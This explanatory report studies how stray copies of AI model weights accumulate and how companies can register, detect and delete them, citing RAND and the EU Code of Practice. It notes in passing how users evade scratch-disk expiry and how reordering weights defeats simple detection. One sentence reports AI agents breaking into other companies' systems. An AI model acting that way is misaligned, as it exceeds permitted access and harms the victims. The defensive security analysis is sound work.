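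*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that two formats, Safetensors and GGUF, account for over 90% of model storage on Hugging Face. Safetensors is popular for training and fine-tuning, and GGUF for quantized models that run on modest hardware. ByteCheckpoint can export to Safetensors. A developer who wants to train a model further in one program and run it in another may well need two or three versions of the same weights.

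Quantization tends to produce several versions as well. An engineer copies the 16-bit weights to a machine with enough memory, runs the quantization software and tests the result. If the scores have dropped too far, the engineer changes the rounding method or leaves some sensitive layers at higher precision, then tries again. Every attempt that works is another usable copy of the model, including those the engineer rejects for losing a point or two. The K2 Team's quantized builds average nearly four per model, and there were very likely failed attempts too. The quantized files are also the ones people most want to move, since they were made to run the model on smaller machines.

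Fine-tuning jobs start from a copy of the base model, save checkpoints as they run, and end with either an adapter or another full-size model. Over six months, Wan and colleagues recorded 68,621 post-training uses of the software that ByteDance's users typically choose for large language models, five times as many as in pre-training. It is hard to say how many finished models these produced. In Shanghai, about 40% of all jobs failed, and many of the rest must have been experiments that nobody needed a week later. But an experiment with poor results can still leave a complete model on the disk, and its owner has little reason to think about it again.

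### Caches, scratch disks, backups and laptops

Software that downloads a model usually keeps a cached copy to avoid downloading it again. Hugging Face's standard tools put this copy in a hidden folder in the user's home directory by default. A careful researcher may delete the project folder after an experiment but overlook the cached copy.

At the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, Penke and colleagues had trouble with default settings that sent large amounts of cached data to the wrong parts of the storage system, where it filled up space. In a company with secret weights, the same defaults could put a copy of a model somewhere the security team had never considered.

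OpenGPT-X used about 800 TB of scratch storage at Jülich, compared with 15 TB of the more permanent project space. The project frequently hit its limits on both total size and number of files. In response, staff helped users clear out unused data and applied for more space.

A full training checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, the size the project eventually released, takes up about 98 GB at 14 bytes per parameter, so the scratch space could have held about 8,000 of them. The real number was surely much lower, because the space also held training data and caches, and Penke and colleagues do not break the total down. OpenGPT-X also meant to publish its work, so its users had less reason to clean up their files than the staff of a company with secrets. But they had to do so from time to time because the disks were full, and a company that can always buy more storage lacks that reason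 to clean up.

Backups can preserve a copy long after its owner has deleted it. Suppose a company backs up its home directories every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. A researcher puts a quantized model in a home directory on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday. The backups from Monday and Tuesday night still contain it, and the second will not expire for about three months. Organizations often leave scratch disks out of their backups because the files there are large and meant to be temporary. Home directories are more likely to be backed up, and download caches go there by default.

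The evidence is weakest for copies on laptops. RAND's security levels forbid keeping weights on local devices from SL2 upwards, but nobody seems to have measured how often researchers at AI companies do it. They have an obvious reason to use a local machine when a five-minute test would otherwise mean a long wait in the queue. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluation jobs waited longer than any other kind, even though they were short and needed few GPUs, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pre-training. The local copy is most likely a small or heavily quantized model, or an adapter and its base model.

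### Duplicates in public repositories

The largest measurements of duplicate models come from Hugging Face, where the models are public and nobody has a security reason to avoid copying them. Wang and colleagues compared the hashes of 5,688,779 model files there and found that 1,182,818, about one in five, exactly duplicated another. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate, often because a user had re-uploaded someone else's model unchanged when a link to the original would have been enough.

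It would be wrong to apply that rate to a company's private storage, but the habit may well carry over. People like to keep their own copy of something they depend on, even when the original is easy to reach, because then nobody else can move or change it.

Comparing hashes also misses most of the repetition. In a sample of 1,742 repositories totaling 20.16 TB, Wang and colleagues saved 0.78 TB, or 4%, by storing identical files once. They saved 49.5% when they also looked for identical blocks of weights inside different files and stored fine-tuned models as differences from their base. Part of that saving came from ordinary compression, but much of it depended on many files being slightly altered versions of one another. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better method, developed later by some of the same researchers, saved 70.5% on a larger sample.

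Adapters made up 22% of the repositories in the first sample but only 0.09% of the storage. If companies behave similarly, which is uncertain, a fine-tuning project will more often leave behind a full-size model than an adapter. Across all of Hugging Face, fine-tuned models took up 99.1% of model storage by 2025.

Most of these models do not come with a record of their origin. Lan and colleagues found in March 2026 that only 25.8% of 2.75 million repositories named the model or family they came from. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half did not, and some labels were wrong because users had copied them from other repositories. The people who published these models wanted others to use them. Files that a researcher saved to a scratch disk for private use are unlikely to have better labels, unless the company's software adds them automatically.

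### An illustrative count

The studies from Shanghai and ByteDance describe developers' own systems but count jobs rather than files, while the studies of Hugging Face count only public files. None of them shows how many copies of a single unreleased model a company has at a given time, and probably no developer has published that number.

The following invented example shows how the causes add up. It counts every file or set of files that contains the complete weights of a single trillion-parameter model after a few months of work. The sizes assume 14 bytes per parameter for training checkpoints, 4 bits for quantized versions and 16 bits for everything else.

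| Kind of copy | Number | Total size | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 20 | 280 TB | Software saved them on a schedule |
| Weights-only exports for evaluation | 20 | 40 TB | Software made one for each checkpoint |
| Format conversions | 2 | 4 TB | Someone ran a conversion tool |
| Quantized versions | 2 | 1 TB | Someone ran a quantization tool |
| Copies on scratch disks | 3 | 6 TB | Someone copied the files for an experiment |
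| Merged fine-tunes | 2 | 4 TB | Someone merged an adapter and saved the result |
| **Full-model copies** | **49** | **335 TB** | |

The team also has 10 adapters, which do not count as full copies.

The total depends heavily on assumptions about the files that the software creates automatically. If the training software kept only its two latest checkpoints and the evaluation software deleted each export after use, the total would fall from 49 to 11. If a backup system copied all of these disks, the original total would double to 98.

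Software made 40 of the copies, and two settings control that number. An administrator could change both in an afternoon, although the researchers might object to losing the older checkpoints. The other nine came from separate decisions by people who each had a reason at the time, and no single setting would have prevented them. They are also easy to overlook, because they take up only 15 of the 335 TB and add very little to the company's storage bill.

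At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers make such copies and that the internal network may hold several untracked ones, for instance because a researcher has put the weights on a separate server to work with them. But each copy must meet the same encryption and access control requirements as the original, and none may become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A converted or quantized version on a properly protected server could meet that standard, but the three copies on scratch disks probably would not.

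## Whether file size discourages copying

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, and a file that large could limit copying in three ways. Suppose an engineer wants the weights on an office workstation for an afternoon of tests. If the engineer sees that the transfer would take four hours and runs the tests on the server instead, the file's size has deterred the copy. If the engineer starts the transfer and the security team notices two terabytes going to the workstation, the size has helped the team detect it. If the network's outbound data limit is so low that someone can stop the transfer long before it finishes, the size has helped prevent the copy.

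A company has to build and maintain monitors to detect copying and limits to prevent it. Deterrence by file size requires neither, which makes it attractive to rely on.

RAND's 2024 report assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow substantially, which it says makes unauthorized duplication or theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, similarly says in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that the size of the weights gives defenders an advantage once they limit the rate of outbound traffic. Both claims are about detecting or preventing copying, and neither source says that a file's size discourages staff from copying it.

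Someone who does want to claim that needs three premises:

1. The files are large.
2. Large files are slow or costly to move with the tools that staff have.
3. Staff respond to the delay or the cost by not copying.

### How large the files are now

Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file".

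File sizes are known more precisely for open models, and they depend on more than the number of parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 GB (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K2.5, released six months later, also has a trillion parameters but takes up only 595 GB (Willison, 2026), mostly because Moonshot had moved from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but at 1.56 TB it is only 1.6 times as large.

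A frontier developer's main model is a large file, and RAND was right to expect growth. But 4-bit formats have offset much of that growth, and developers can't repeat the saving many times because few bits are left to remove. Many of the other files that count as copies or need protection, such as adapters and small quantized models, are not large.

### How long a transfer takes

The times below assume the connection runs at its full rated speed and carries no other traffic. The 14 TB file is a full training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, the 35 GB file is a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and the 168 MB file is the rank-16 adapter from the earlier example.

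| File | External drive, 1 GB/s | Network, 10 Gb/s | Network, 1 Gb/s | Network, 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint, 14 TB | 3.9 hours | 3.1 hours | 31 hours | 13 days |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 26 minutes | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| Any 1 TB file | 17 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 4-bit model, 35 GB | 35 seconds | 28 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 47 minutes |
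| Adapter, 168 MB | Under a second | Under a second | 1.3 seconds | 13 seconds |

A network connection rated at 10 gigabits per second can move 1.25 gigabytes (GB) per second, which copies a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Real networks are often slower than their rating. *What Broke & Why* reports 50 MB per second for network storage, and at that speed a terabyte takes 5.6 hours. Developers who ran *Kimi K3* on a laptop measured 0.94 GB per second with an external drive in a USB enclosure, or about 18 minutes per terabyte.

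How long a large file takes to copy depends on the network. A terabyte takes most of a day over a home connection, even in the best case, but would take a little over five minutes over the 25 Gb/s links inside Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre. Most of the work for which staff copy weights, such as evaluation and quantization, runs inside the data centre.

Copying a file also takes a person much less effort than the waiting time suggests. An engineer who starts a transfer at six in the evening and goes home has spent perhaps a minute on a copy that takes all night. When software makes copies on a schedule, nobody waits. In the illustrative count of 49 full-model copies, software made 40, so deterring people from copying would have prevented at most nine.

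Large file sizes can even encourage copying, because large models are slow to load over a network. A 2 TB model that takes 11 minutes to load over Shanghai's network would load in under three minutes from a local disk that reads 12.78 GB per second, the speed the Kimi K3 developers measured inside their laptop. Making the local copy takes about as long as loading the model once over the network, so the copy starts to save time from the second test. A local copy of a small model would save only a few seconds, so few people would bother to make one.

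### What fits on a laptop or desktop

Disk space is no longer much of an obstacle to keeping model weights on a laptop, though memory limits which models the laptop can run at a reasonable speed. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists up to 8 TB of storage and 128 GB of memory for the top model. That disk could hold five copies of Kimi K3 or four copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, but not a 14 TB training checkpoint.

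Memory is scarcer. In August, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 GB. MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) reported that the 512 GB version would arrive in late October at well above $10,000. According to TechRepublic's *Apple’s Mac Studio Memory Limits Narrow Its AI Workstation Pitch*, a worldwide shortage of memory chips had led Apple to withdraw the previous 512 GB version in March and, it appears, the 256 GB version in May, leaving buyers of that model with a maximum of 96 GB.

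Mixture-of-experts models have recently weakened the argument that an engineer has no use for a model that doesn't fit in memory. Software can leave the experts on disk, read only the few used for each token, and keep the rest of the model in memory. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes an early result in which Dan Woods ran a 397-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 48 GB of memory. Within a week, Willison (2026) reported, others were running a trillion-parameter model on laptops with this method.

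The table shows how fast some of these set-ups generate text. The last column assumes about 670 tokens for a 500-word answer and excludes the time the model takes to process the question.

| Machine | Model | File size | Tokens per second | Time for a 500-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 658 GB | 15 | 45 seconds |
| MacBook Pro, 48 GB | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 120 GB | 5.5 | 2 minutes |
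| Apple M4 Max computer, 128 GB | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 595 GB as released | 1.7 | 7 minutes |
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.05 TB | 0.33 | 34 minutes |

The Mac Studios are the only machines here that hold the whole model in memory. Willison (2025) quotes the developer who set them up as saying that the model ran in its native format with no loss in quality. The Kimi K3 setup is much rougher. Its developers rounded the expert weights again, from about 4 bits to 3, which introduced an average error of 19.4% in those weights. They report that the laptop reads about 17 GB from disk for every token, and that each token takes thirteen seconds from an external drive.

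Half an hour per answer is too slow for an evaluation with thousands of questions, but it might be fast enough for an engineer who wants to look at a few outputs or check that a conversion worked. Two Mac Studios are fast enough for everyday use and cost less than many companies spend on an engineer's computing in a month or two. At a company with secret weights, the weights stored on a pair of these machines under a desk would be a serious unmanaged copy.

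### Taking a smaller file instead

An engineer put off by a slow transfer can copy a smaller version of the model. Over a 1 Gb/s connection, the largest K2-Horizon model takes an hour and 40 minutes to copy at full size but about half an hour when quantized to 4 bits, which the engineer may well find acceptable.

Researchers do accept lower precision to fit a model into limited memory. *Reading Between the Dots*, for example, used 4-bit copies. The researchers had no reason to avoid copying, since the models are public, but they ran into the same memory limit that a company's staff would, and they used smaller copies rather than give up on the study.

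Some models are released only at about 4 bits, so no one has to give up precision to get a smaller file. According to the Hugging Face user hudabey, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits, but the most precise version Moonshot has released takes up 1.56 TB.

File size affects which copy people make as well as whether they make one. This could leave a company worse off. If staff avoid a 2 TB file and pass around a 500 GB version instead, the copies are nearly as valuable, fit on more machines and are easier to miss in a list of large transfers.

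Some jobs need the original weights. Nobody can properly resume training from a 4-bit file, and studying how rounding affects a model requires the unrounded weights. But these jobs mostly run on the cluster, where the network is fast. Making a smaller version also requires loading the full weights at least once, but this is no longer an obstacle for others once one colleague leaves a quantized version on a shared disk.

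### How people respond to delay

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI researchers copy less when files are bigger. The closest evidence is an experiment on ordinary internet users. For *Please Continue to Hold*, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues paid 800 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to count how often the word "said" appears in ten pages of *Ulysses* in early 2010. One group could turn the pages freely. Everyone else had to wait ten seconds before each new page, and what they read about the reason for the delay varied by group. Anyone who submitted an answer without reaching the tenth page counted as a cheat.

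| What people read before starting | Reason shown during the delay | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | No delay | 12.6% |
| Nothing about security | "Loading" | 26.4% |
| Nothing about security | "Performing security scan" | 28.7% |
| A warning about viruses in documents | "Performing security scan" | 17.5% |
| A warning about viruses in documents | "Adjusting document width" | 24.0% |

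The three remaining groups, which read explanations unrelated to security, cheated at rates of 27% to 30%. Egelman and colleagues concluded that people put up with a delay if they understand the threat and believe the delay protects them from it. A vague mention of security did not help, and neither did a proper warning when the delay seemed to have some other cause.

The group that read the warning and then waited for "Adjusting document width" is probably the best match for an engineer at an AI company, who has had security training and knows that the weights are valuable. But a slow transfer looks like an ordinary nuisance, and it is one, since nobody made the file large to protect it. If the result carries over, people will look for obvious ways around the delay, such as a smaller file or a faster disk.

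The experiment is a doubtful guide to how engineers handle model weights. Participants earned 11 cents, faced delays of a minute or two in total, and risked nothing by cheating, while an engineer may wait for hours and risks losing a job. Cheating in the experiment also meant skipping work, whereas an engineer who avoids a slow transfer might be following the rules.

The experiment is also limited as a test of deterrence because participants could abandon the task and go without the money, and Egelman and colleagues had no data on those who did. Those participants are the equivalent of engineers who decide that a copy isn't worth the wait. The experiment shows that delay made shortcuts more common among people who finished, but not how many people it put off altogether. Most of those who finished waited, and even in the group that cheated most, about 70% read to the end.

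### What the known leaks show

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also reportedly leaked in July 2024, after RAND's report. The sizes below are calculated from the models' parameter counts and formats, and the upload times assume a good home connection.

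| Leak | What leaked | Approximate size | Upload time at 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Four models with 117 billion parameters in all, at 16 bits | 235 GB | 5.2 hours |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A quantized model with 70 billion parameters | 40 GB at 4 bits | 53 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | One model with 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits | 810 GB | 18 hours |

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, which it was giving to researchers who applied, someone shared the files through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass on the parts of a file they have already downloaded, so the first uploader needs to send only about one full copy, however many people want it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized version of a Mistral model. The Llama 3.1 files reportedly appeared online a day before Meta published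 the model, and it is not clear who uploaded them.

Later cases are less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, which announced two open models in August 2025, includes an example prompt stating that details about one of them had leaked in the previous days. The table omits this case because details such as the number of experts are not weights. The model would still have been easy to move. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face lists the weights as seven files, the first of them 10.5 GB, and the whole model takes up around 65 GB.

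These leaks show that a file size of hundreds of gigabytes does not deter everyone from copying weights. Somebody uploaded 235 GB, and somebody else apparently uploaded 810 GB to get a day's head start. Many people then downloaded the files.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are much weaker evidence about whether file size discourages a company's own staff from making copies. As far as anyone knows, the leakers were outsiders whom the developers had trusted with a copy. They wanted to publish the files, and someone with that goal will put up with more delay than an engineer who wants to save ten minutes. Size might therefore deter the engineer even though it didn't deter the leakers. However, the engineer usually has a much faster connection and doesn't need to send anything outside the building.

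The cases are also a skewed sample, because a leak becomes known only when someone publishes the files. The sample leaves out copies that employees left on scratch disks and copies that they decided not to make. None of the leaked models was larger than a terabyte, so the cases provide no evidence about files the size of today's largest.

### Where size probably does discourage copying

The argument that file size deters copying is strongest for the largest models in their most precise form, sent from a data centre to an office or a home. A full training checkpoint for a model as large as Kimi K3, trained with the Adam optimizer, would take up about 39 TB. It would not fit on any laptop, and transferring it at 1 Gb/s would take more than three and a half days. Even for the 1.56 TB release, Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open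 weights are here*. An engineer would have little reason to take the checkpoint home, since using it would require a system like this, and anyone with access to one could use the checkpoint there.

Figures from Hugging Face are also weak evidence that file size discourages copying. Exact duplicates were a fifth of the files that Wang and colleagues counted, but only 4% of the storage in their smaller sample. This is consistent with people duplicating small models more readily than large ones. However, the two figures come from different samples, and there may be many more small models to duplicate.

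Limited storage also discourages copying. The OpenGPT-X project at Jülich kept running into its storage limits, and an engineer with a 1 TB allowance cannot keep a 2 TB model. A quota like this is easy to set and probably prevents more copying than long transfer times do, but it only works when the file is large, so it does nothing about a 35 GB model.

A terabyte transfer may also stand out, which gives staff another reason not to start one if they know somebody would ask about it. This discourages copying only on networks where such transfers are rare. A terabyte going to one laptop is conspicuous on an office network, but a large training cluster may write 14 petabytes of checkpoints a day, and another terabyte adds less than a hundredth of a percent to that. Staff on the cluster have little reason to expect a question unless the company monitors specifically for copies of weights.

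File size probably keeps the biggest files off laptops but does little to keep them off scratch disks and evaluation servers. A company could check this at little expense using its storage logs, which should show how often people copied the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model, and to where. If staff often copied the 4-bit version out of the controlled store but rarely copied the 16-bit version, size would be discouraging them from copying the larger file.

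## Finding, recording and deleting copies

The size of model weights does little to discourage copying inside a data centre, so a company has to find its stray copies, record where they are and delete the ones it no longer needs. A copy is authorized if someone entitled to approve it has done so, recorded if it appears in the company's register, and protected if it is encrypted on a system that restricts and logs access. A copy can have any one of these properties without the other two.

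| Example | Authorized | Recorded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approved a copy for a week of evaluation in March, and in June it is still on the test server's open disk | Yes | No | No |
| A search found a copy on a shared scratch disk yesterday, and the security team has listed it but not yet dealt with it | No | Yes | No |
| A researcher put a copy on an encrypted, access-controlled server without asking or telling anyone | No | No | Yes |

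Forgotten evaluation copies are probably the most common of these, because nobody broke a rule by making them. An approval with an end date would have given somebody a reason to delete them. Listing a copy on a scratch disk in a register doesn't make it safer. It can add risk, because a thief who reads the register learns where the weakest copies are, so the register needs protection too.

### RAND's rules for copies at SL2

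RAND's SL2 recommendations focus more on protecting copies than on recording them. Companies that follow them must keep weights on protected servers rather than on laptops or arbitrary file systems, use at least 256-bit encryption, and hold the encryption keys in a key management system, a guarded service that stores keys and gives them to approved users. Staff who work with the weights must log in with a physical security key, and the company must record their actions in a log that nobody can edit.

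To enforce all this, a company can either install a mechanism that prevents non-compliant copies or search its network for them regularly.

It makes some sense for RAND to tolerate untracked copies at SL2, where the assumed attacker is a professional hacker making a moderate effort. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, and an outside hacker gains little if a well-protected copy is missing from a list. But RAND also calls it critical at SL2 to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and it is hard to see how a company could confirm that it has done so without tracking them. A search for non-compliant copies must also find the compliant ones to tell them apart, and adding those to a register then takes almost no extra work.

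### The European register

The *Code of Practice*, in its security appendix, first asks signatories to account for all stored copies of unreleased weights by keeping a secure internal register of every device and location that holds them. It also asks them to manage access to those devices, with alerts if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device. Signatories should encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

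The register lists devices and locations rather than files, so a storage server with one approved checkpoint and sixty forgotten ones could appear as a single entry. Since the stated aim is accountability over all copies, a company would be wise to list the files too.

The alerts have a similar gap. An unmanaged device usually means one that the employer does not administer, such as a personal laptop. A scratch disk in the company's cluster is part of a managed device, so a copy there may not set off an alert, even though it is outside controlled storage. The decryption rule covers much of this gap, because a readable checkpoint on any disk would violate that rule.

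The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the Code, lets signatories substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. They must justify the substitutes in a report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. The report must also explain how far their security follows relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's weight-security report as an example of such guidance. A company could therefore propose regular searches instead of a register, but it would struggle to show accountability over all copies if it left some untracked.

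These duties last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, unless the model is weaker than one anybody can download. Without a register of its copies, a developer can hardly show that it has deleted them all and that its duties are over.

### Enforcement since August 2026

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights.

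Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which cites Euronews. That investigation followed break-ins at other companies by the two developers' AI agents, a different problem from stray copies of weights. It is unclear how closely the office will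 look at registers.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, the Act's security duties might not apply to copies made during pre-release research, which are the main concern here. Signatories to the Code have less room to argue this because they promise to protect a model throughout its life, including during development.

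### Searching by file type, size and hash

The security team starts a search by listing every file on every disk it can reach. It can then pick out likely copies by size and by file extensions such as ".safetensors" and ".gguf". It has to choose the minimum size carefully, because a minimum of 100 MB would catch the 168 MB adapter from the earlier example but miss a rank-8 version, which takes up 84 MB.

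A search by name misses renamed files, but a scanner can still recognize them by their contents. A Safetensors file opens with a header that lists the name, number format and dimensions of every block of weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir explain in *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracing where models came from. The header takes up only kilobytes, so a scanner can quickly read it and compare the dimensions with those of the company's own models. This does not work on encrypted files or on weights packed inside a compressed archive.

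Next, the team can compare file hashes with those of known checkpoints. Computing a hash means reading the whole file, which takes about 11 hours for a 2 TB model over network storage that delivers 50 MB per second. The search is much faster if the team compares file sizes first and hashes only the files whose size matches a known checkpoint. A matching hash makes it practically certain that the file is an exact copy.

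However, a search by hash misses altered versions. The next table shows the four weights from the earlier quantization example and a version in which a merged adapter has changed each weight by 0.001.

| Version | Weights when the model runs | Same hash as the original? | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12, 0.094, −0.045, 0.031 | Yes | 1 |
| 4-bit | 0.12, 0.08, −0.04, 0.03 | No | 0.997 |
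| Merged with an adapter | 0.121, 0.093, −0.044, 0.032 | No | 0.9999 |

In the 4-bit version, even the first weight is stored differently, as a 4-bit code and a scale instead of the number 0.12.

### Comparing the weights themselves

The last column of the table measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 for lists that are identical or differ only in scale. For long lists of n unrelated numbers, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the result is close to 0, typically around 1/√n. With half a million weights that is about 0.0014, so a rounded copy is easy to tell from an unrelated model.

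Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples roughly half a million weights per type of matrix. It selects positions based on each matrix's role and layer, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes. It can also convert weights from many quantized formats back into ordinary numbers before comparing them. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its 16-bit parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

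The tool can also use the same samples to identify the parents of a merged model and their proportions. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parent models, so the merged model's sample is roughly the same average of the parents' samples. The tool looks for the proportions that best fit the merged model's sample. For one merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool needs a list of possible parents, which a company with a good register would have.

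Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat a simple comparison of weights by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the position of the weights but not what the model does. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that still works after such reordering. The test multiplies the matrices within each block of layers, which cancels out the reordering. It then removes a pattern that all models of this type acquire in training and compares what is left. Staff who copy for convenience have no reason to disguise their copies, and Thakur and Khoury found that simpler comparisons also work on undisguised copies.

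### How often the tests are wrong

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on public models whose publishers had documented the parent model. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. In a benchmark of small language models with about 30 million parameters each, Thakur and Khoury's test scored every related pair higher than any unrelated pair.

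Other tests compare only what the models write. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports the results of one such test, developed by Nikolic and colleagues, on 176 language models.

| Test | What it compares | Related models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of weights | 0 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Thakur and Khoury, small language models | Weights | 0 of 21, with the best cut-off | 0 of 24, with the best cut-off |
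| Nikolic and colleagues' test | Outputs | 14 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |

The output test missed nearly 9% of the related models. At that rate, it would miss about four of the 49 copies in the earlier invented example. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models with several ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the method's shortlists averaged 2.1 models and included the true relatives 96% of the time.

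The perfect scores come from small samples. A test that misses one relative in five would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 13 out of 13. Bin Adil and Aamir left two cases out of the main count. The tool found no match for the first, a model that its developer had enlarged from 32 to 48 layers. The second used a 4-bit format whose packed weights the tool could not read, but the tool still ranked the true parent first using the parts it could read.

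A company searching its own disks has an easier job in some ways, because it has only a few models to look for and does not much need to know which checkpoint a stray file came from. It can also tolerate more false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir set a high cut-off of 0.90 because their results may lead to public accusations of copying, whereas a false alarm inside a company takes somebody a few minutes to check. In their test, the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66 and the lowest for a true parent was 0.94, so a cut-off of 0.70 would have caused no extra errors.

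### Expiry rules on scratch disks

Many shared supercomputers automatically delete scratch files that nobody has opened for a set period, often one to three months. This removes forgotten copies without anyone having to find them, whether the weights are original, quantized or merged.

Users who want to keep their files can get around the deletion rule. A well-known trick is to run a script that opens every file, or updates its date, shortly before the deadline. Others move their files to a home directory, where they do not expire and are backed up every night. The rule can therefore turn a temporary copy into a longer-lasting one. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens at AI companies.

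The security team can also defeat the expiry rule by accident. A hash search opens every file it checks, and on many systems this resets the last-access date the rule uses. Unless the team configures the search to preserve that date, a monthly search could keep every forgotten checkpoint from ever expiring.

Deletion deadlines would work better if they ran from the day someone made the copy and a named owner could renew them for a stated reason. Owners will object less if they can easily get the file back. When the original is in a controlled store, replacing a deleted 2 TB copy takes about 27 minutes over a 10 Gb/s connection. Results that exist only on a scratch disk, such as a new fine-tuned model, need a place in a controlled store before the deadline, or people will have good reason to evade the rule.

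### Snapshots, backups and encryption keys

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the file system's index, and the data stays on the disk until the system reuses the space. Many storage systems also take snapshots, which preserve the state of a disk at a given moment so that users can recover from mistakes. If a snapshot or backup includes a checkpoint, the checkpoint's data remains there until the snapshot or backup expires, even if someone deletes the original file.

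An administrator could track down every snapshot and backup, but destroying an encryption key is far quicker. It works as follows.

1. When someone makes a copy, the software creates a random key for it and encrypts the weights before writing them to disk.
2. The key management system stores the key and gives it only to approved jobs, which decrypt the weights in memory.
3. When the copy is no longer needed, an administrator destroys the key.

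If a copy of the weights is stored encrypted, destroying the key makes every snapshot and backup of that copy unreadable at once, because each contains only the encrypted version. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so destroying it is quick even if the copy takes up terabytes.

This works only if nobody has written the decrypted weights to a disk. A researcher's unencrypted copy on a scratch drive can be read without the key, and so can a quantized version made from the decrypted weights and saved separately. The Code's rule about decrypting only into temporary memory would prevent both, if staff followed it.

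Destroying a key may not be enough if the key management system has its own backups, because restoring an earlier backup brings the key back. At SL5, RAND calls for a policy that rules out any alternative way to retrieve keys. This prevents a destroyed key from being restored, but it also means that losing a key by mistake could destroy a valuable model. Each copy also needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would make the original unreadable too. Ordinary disk encryption is a poor substitute, since it typically uses one key for the whole disk and decrypts files automatically for anyone with permission to read them.

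### Copies that nobody declares

A register can be only as complete as what staff declare, and the missing labels on Hugging Face suggest that staff would leave out a lot.

The objection is much weaker if software makes the entries. In the invented example, software created 40 of the 49 copies, and the same programs could have added each one to the register. The key management system could add many of the rest by creating an entry whenever it issues a key for a new copy. Staff would then only have to declare the copies they make outside these systems, though these are the ones they are most likely to forget.

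Searches can find some unregistered copies, and comparing the results with the register gives a rough estimate of how many are still missing. Suppose the register lists 40 copies and a search finds 36, of which 30 are in the register. The search found 75% of the registered copies. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, its 36 finds are 75% of the true total, which would be 48. The register and the search together cover 46 copies, so about two would still be missing.

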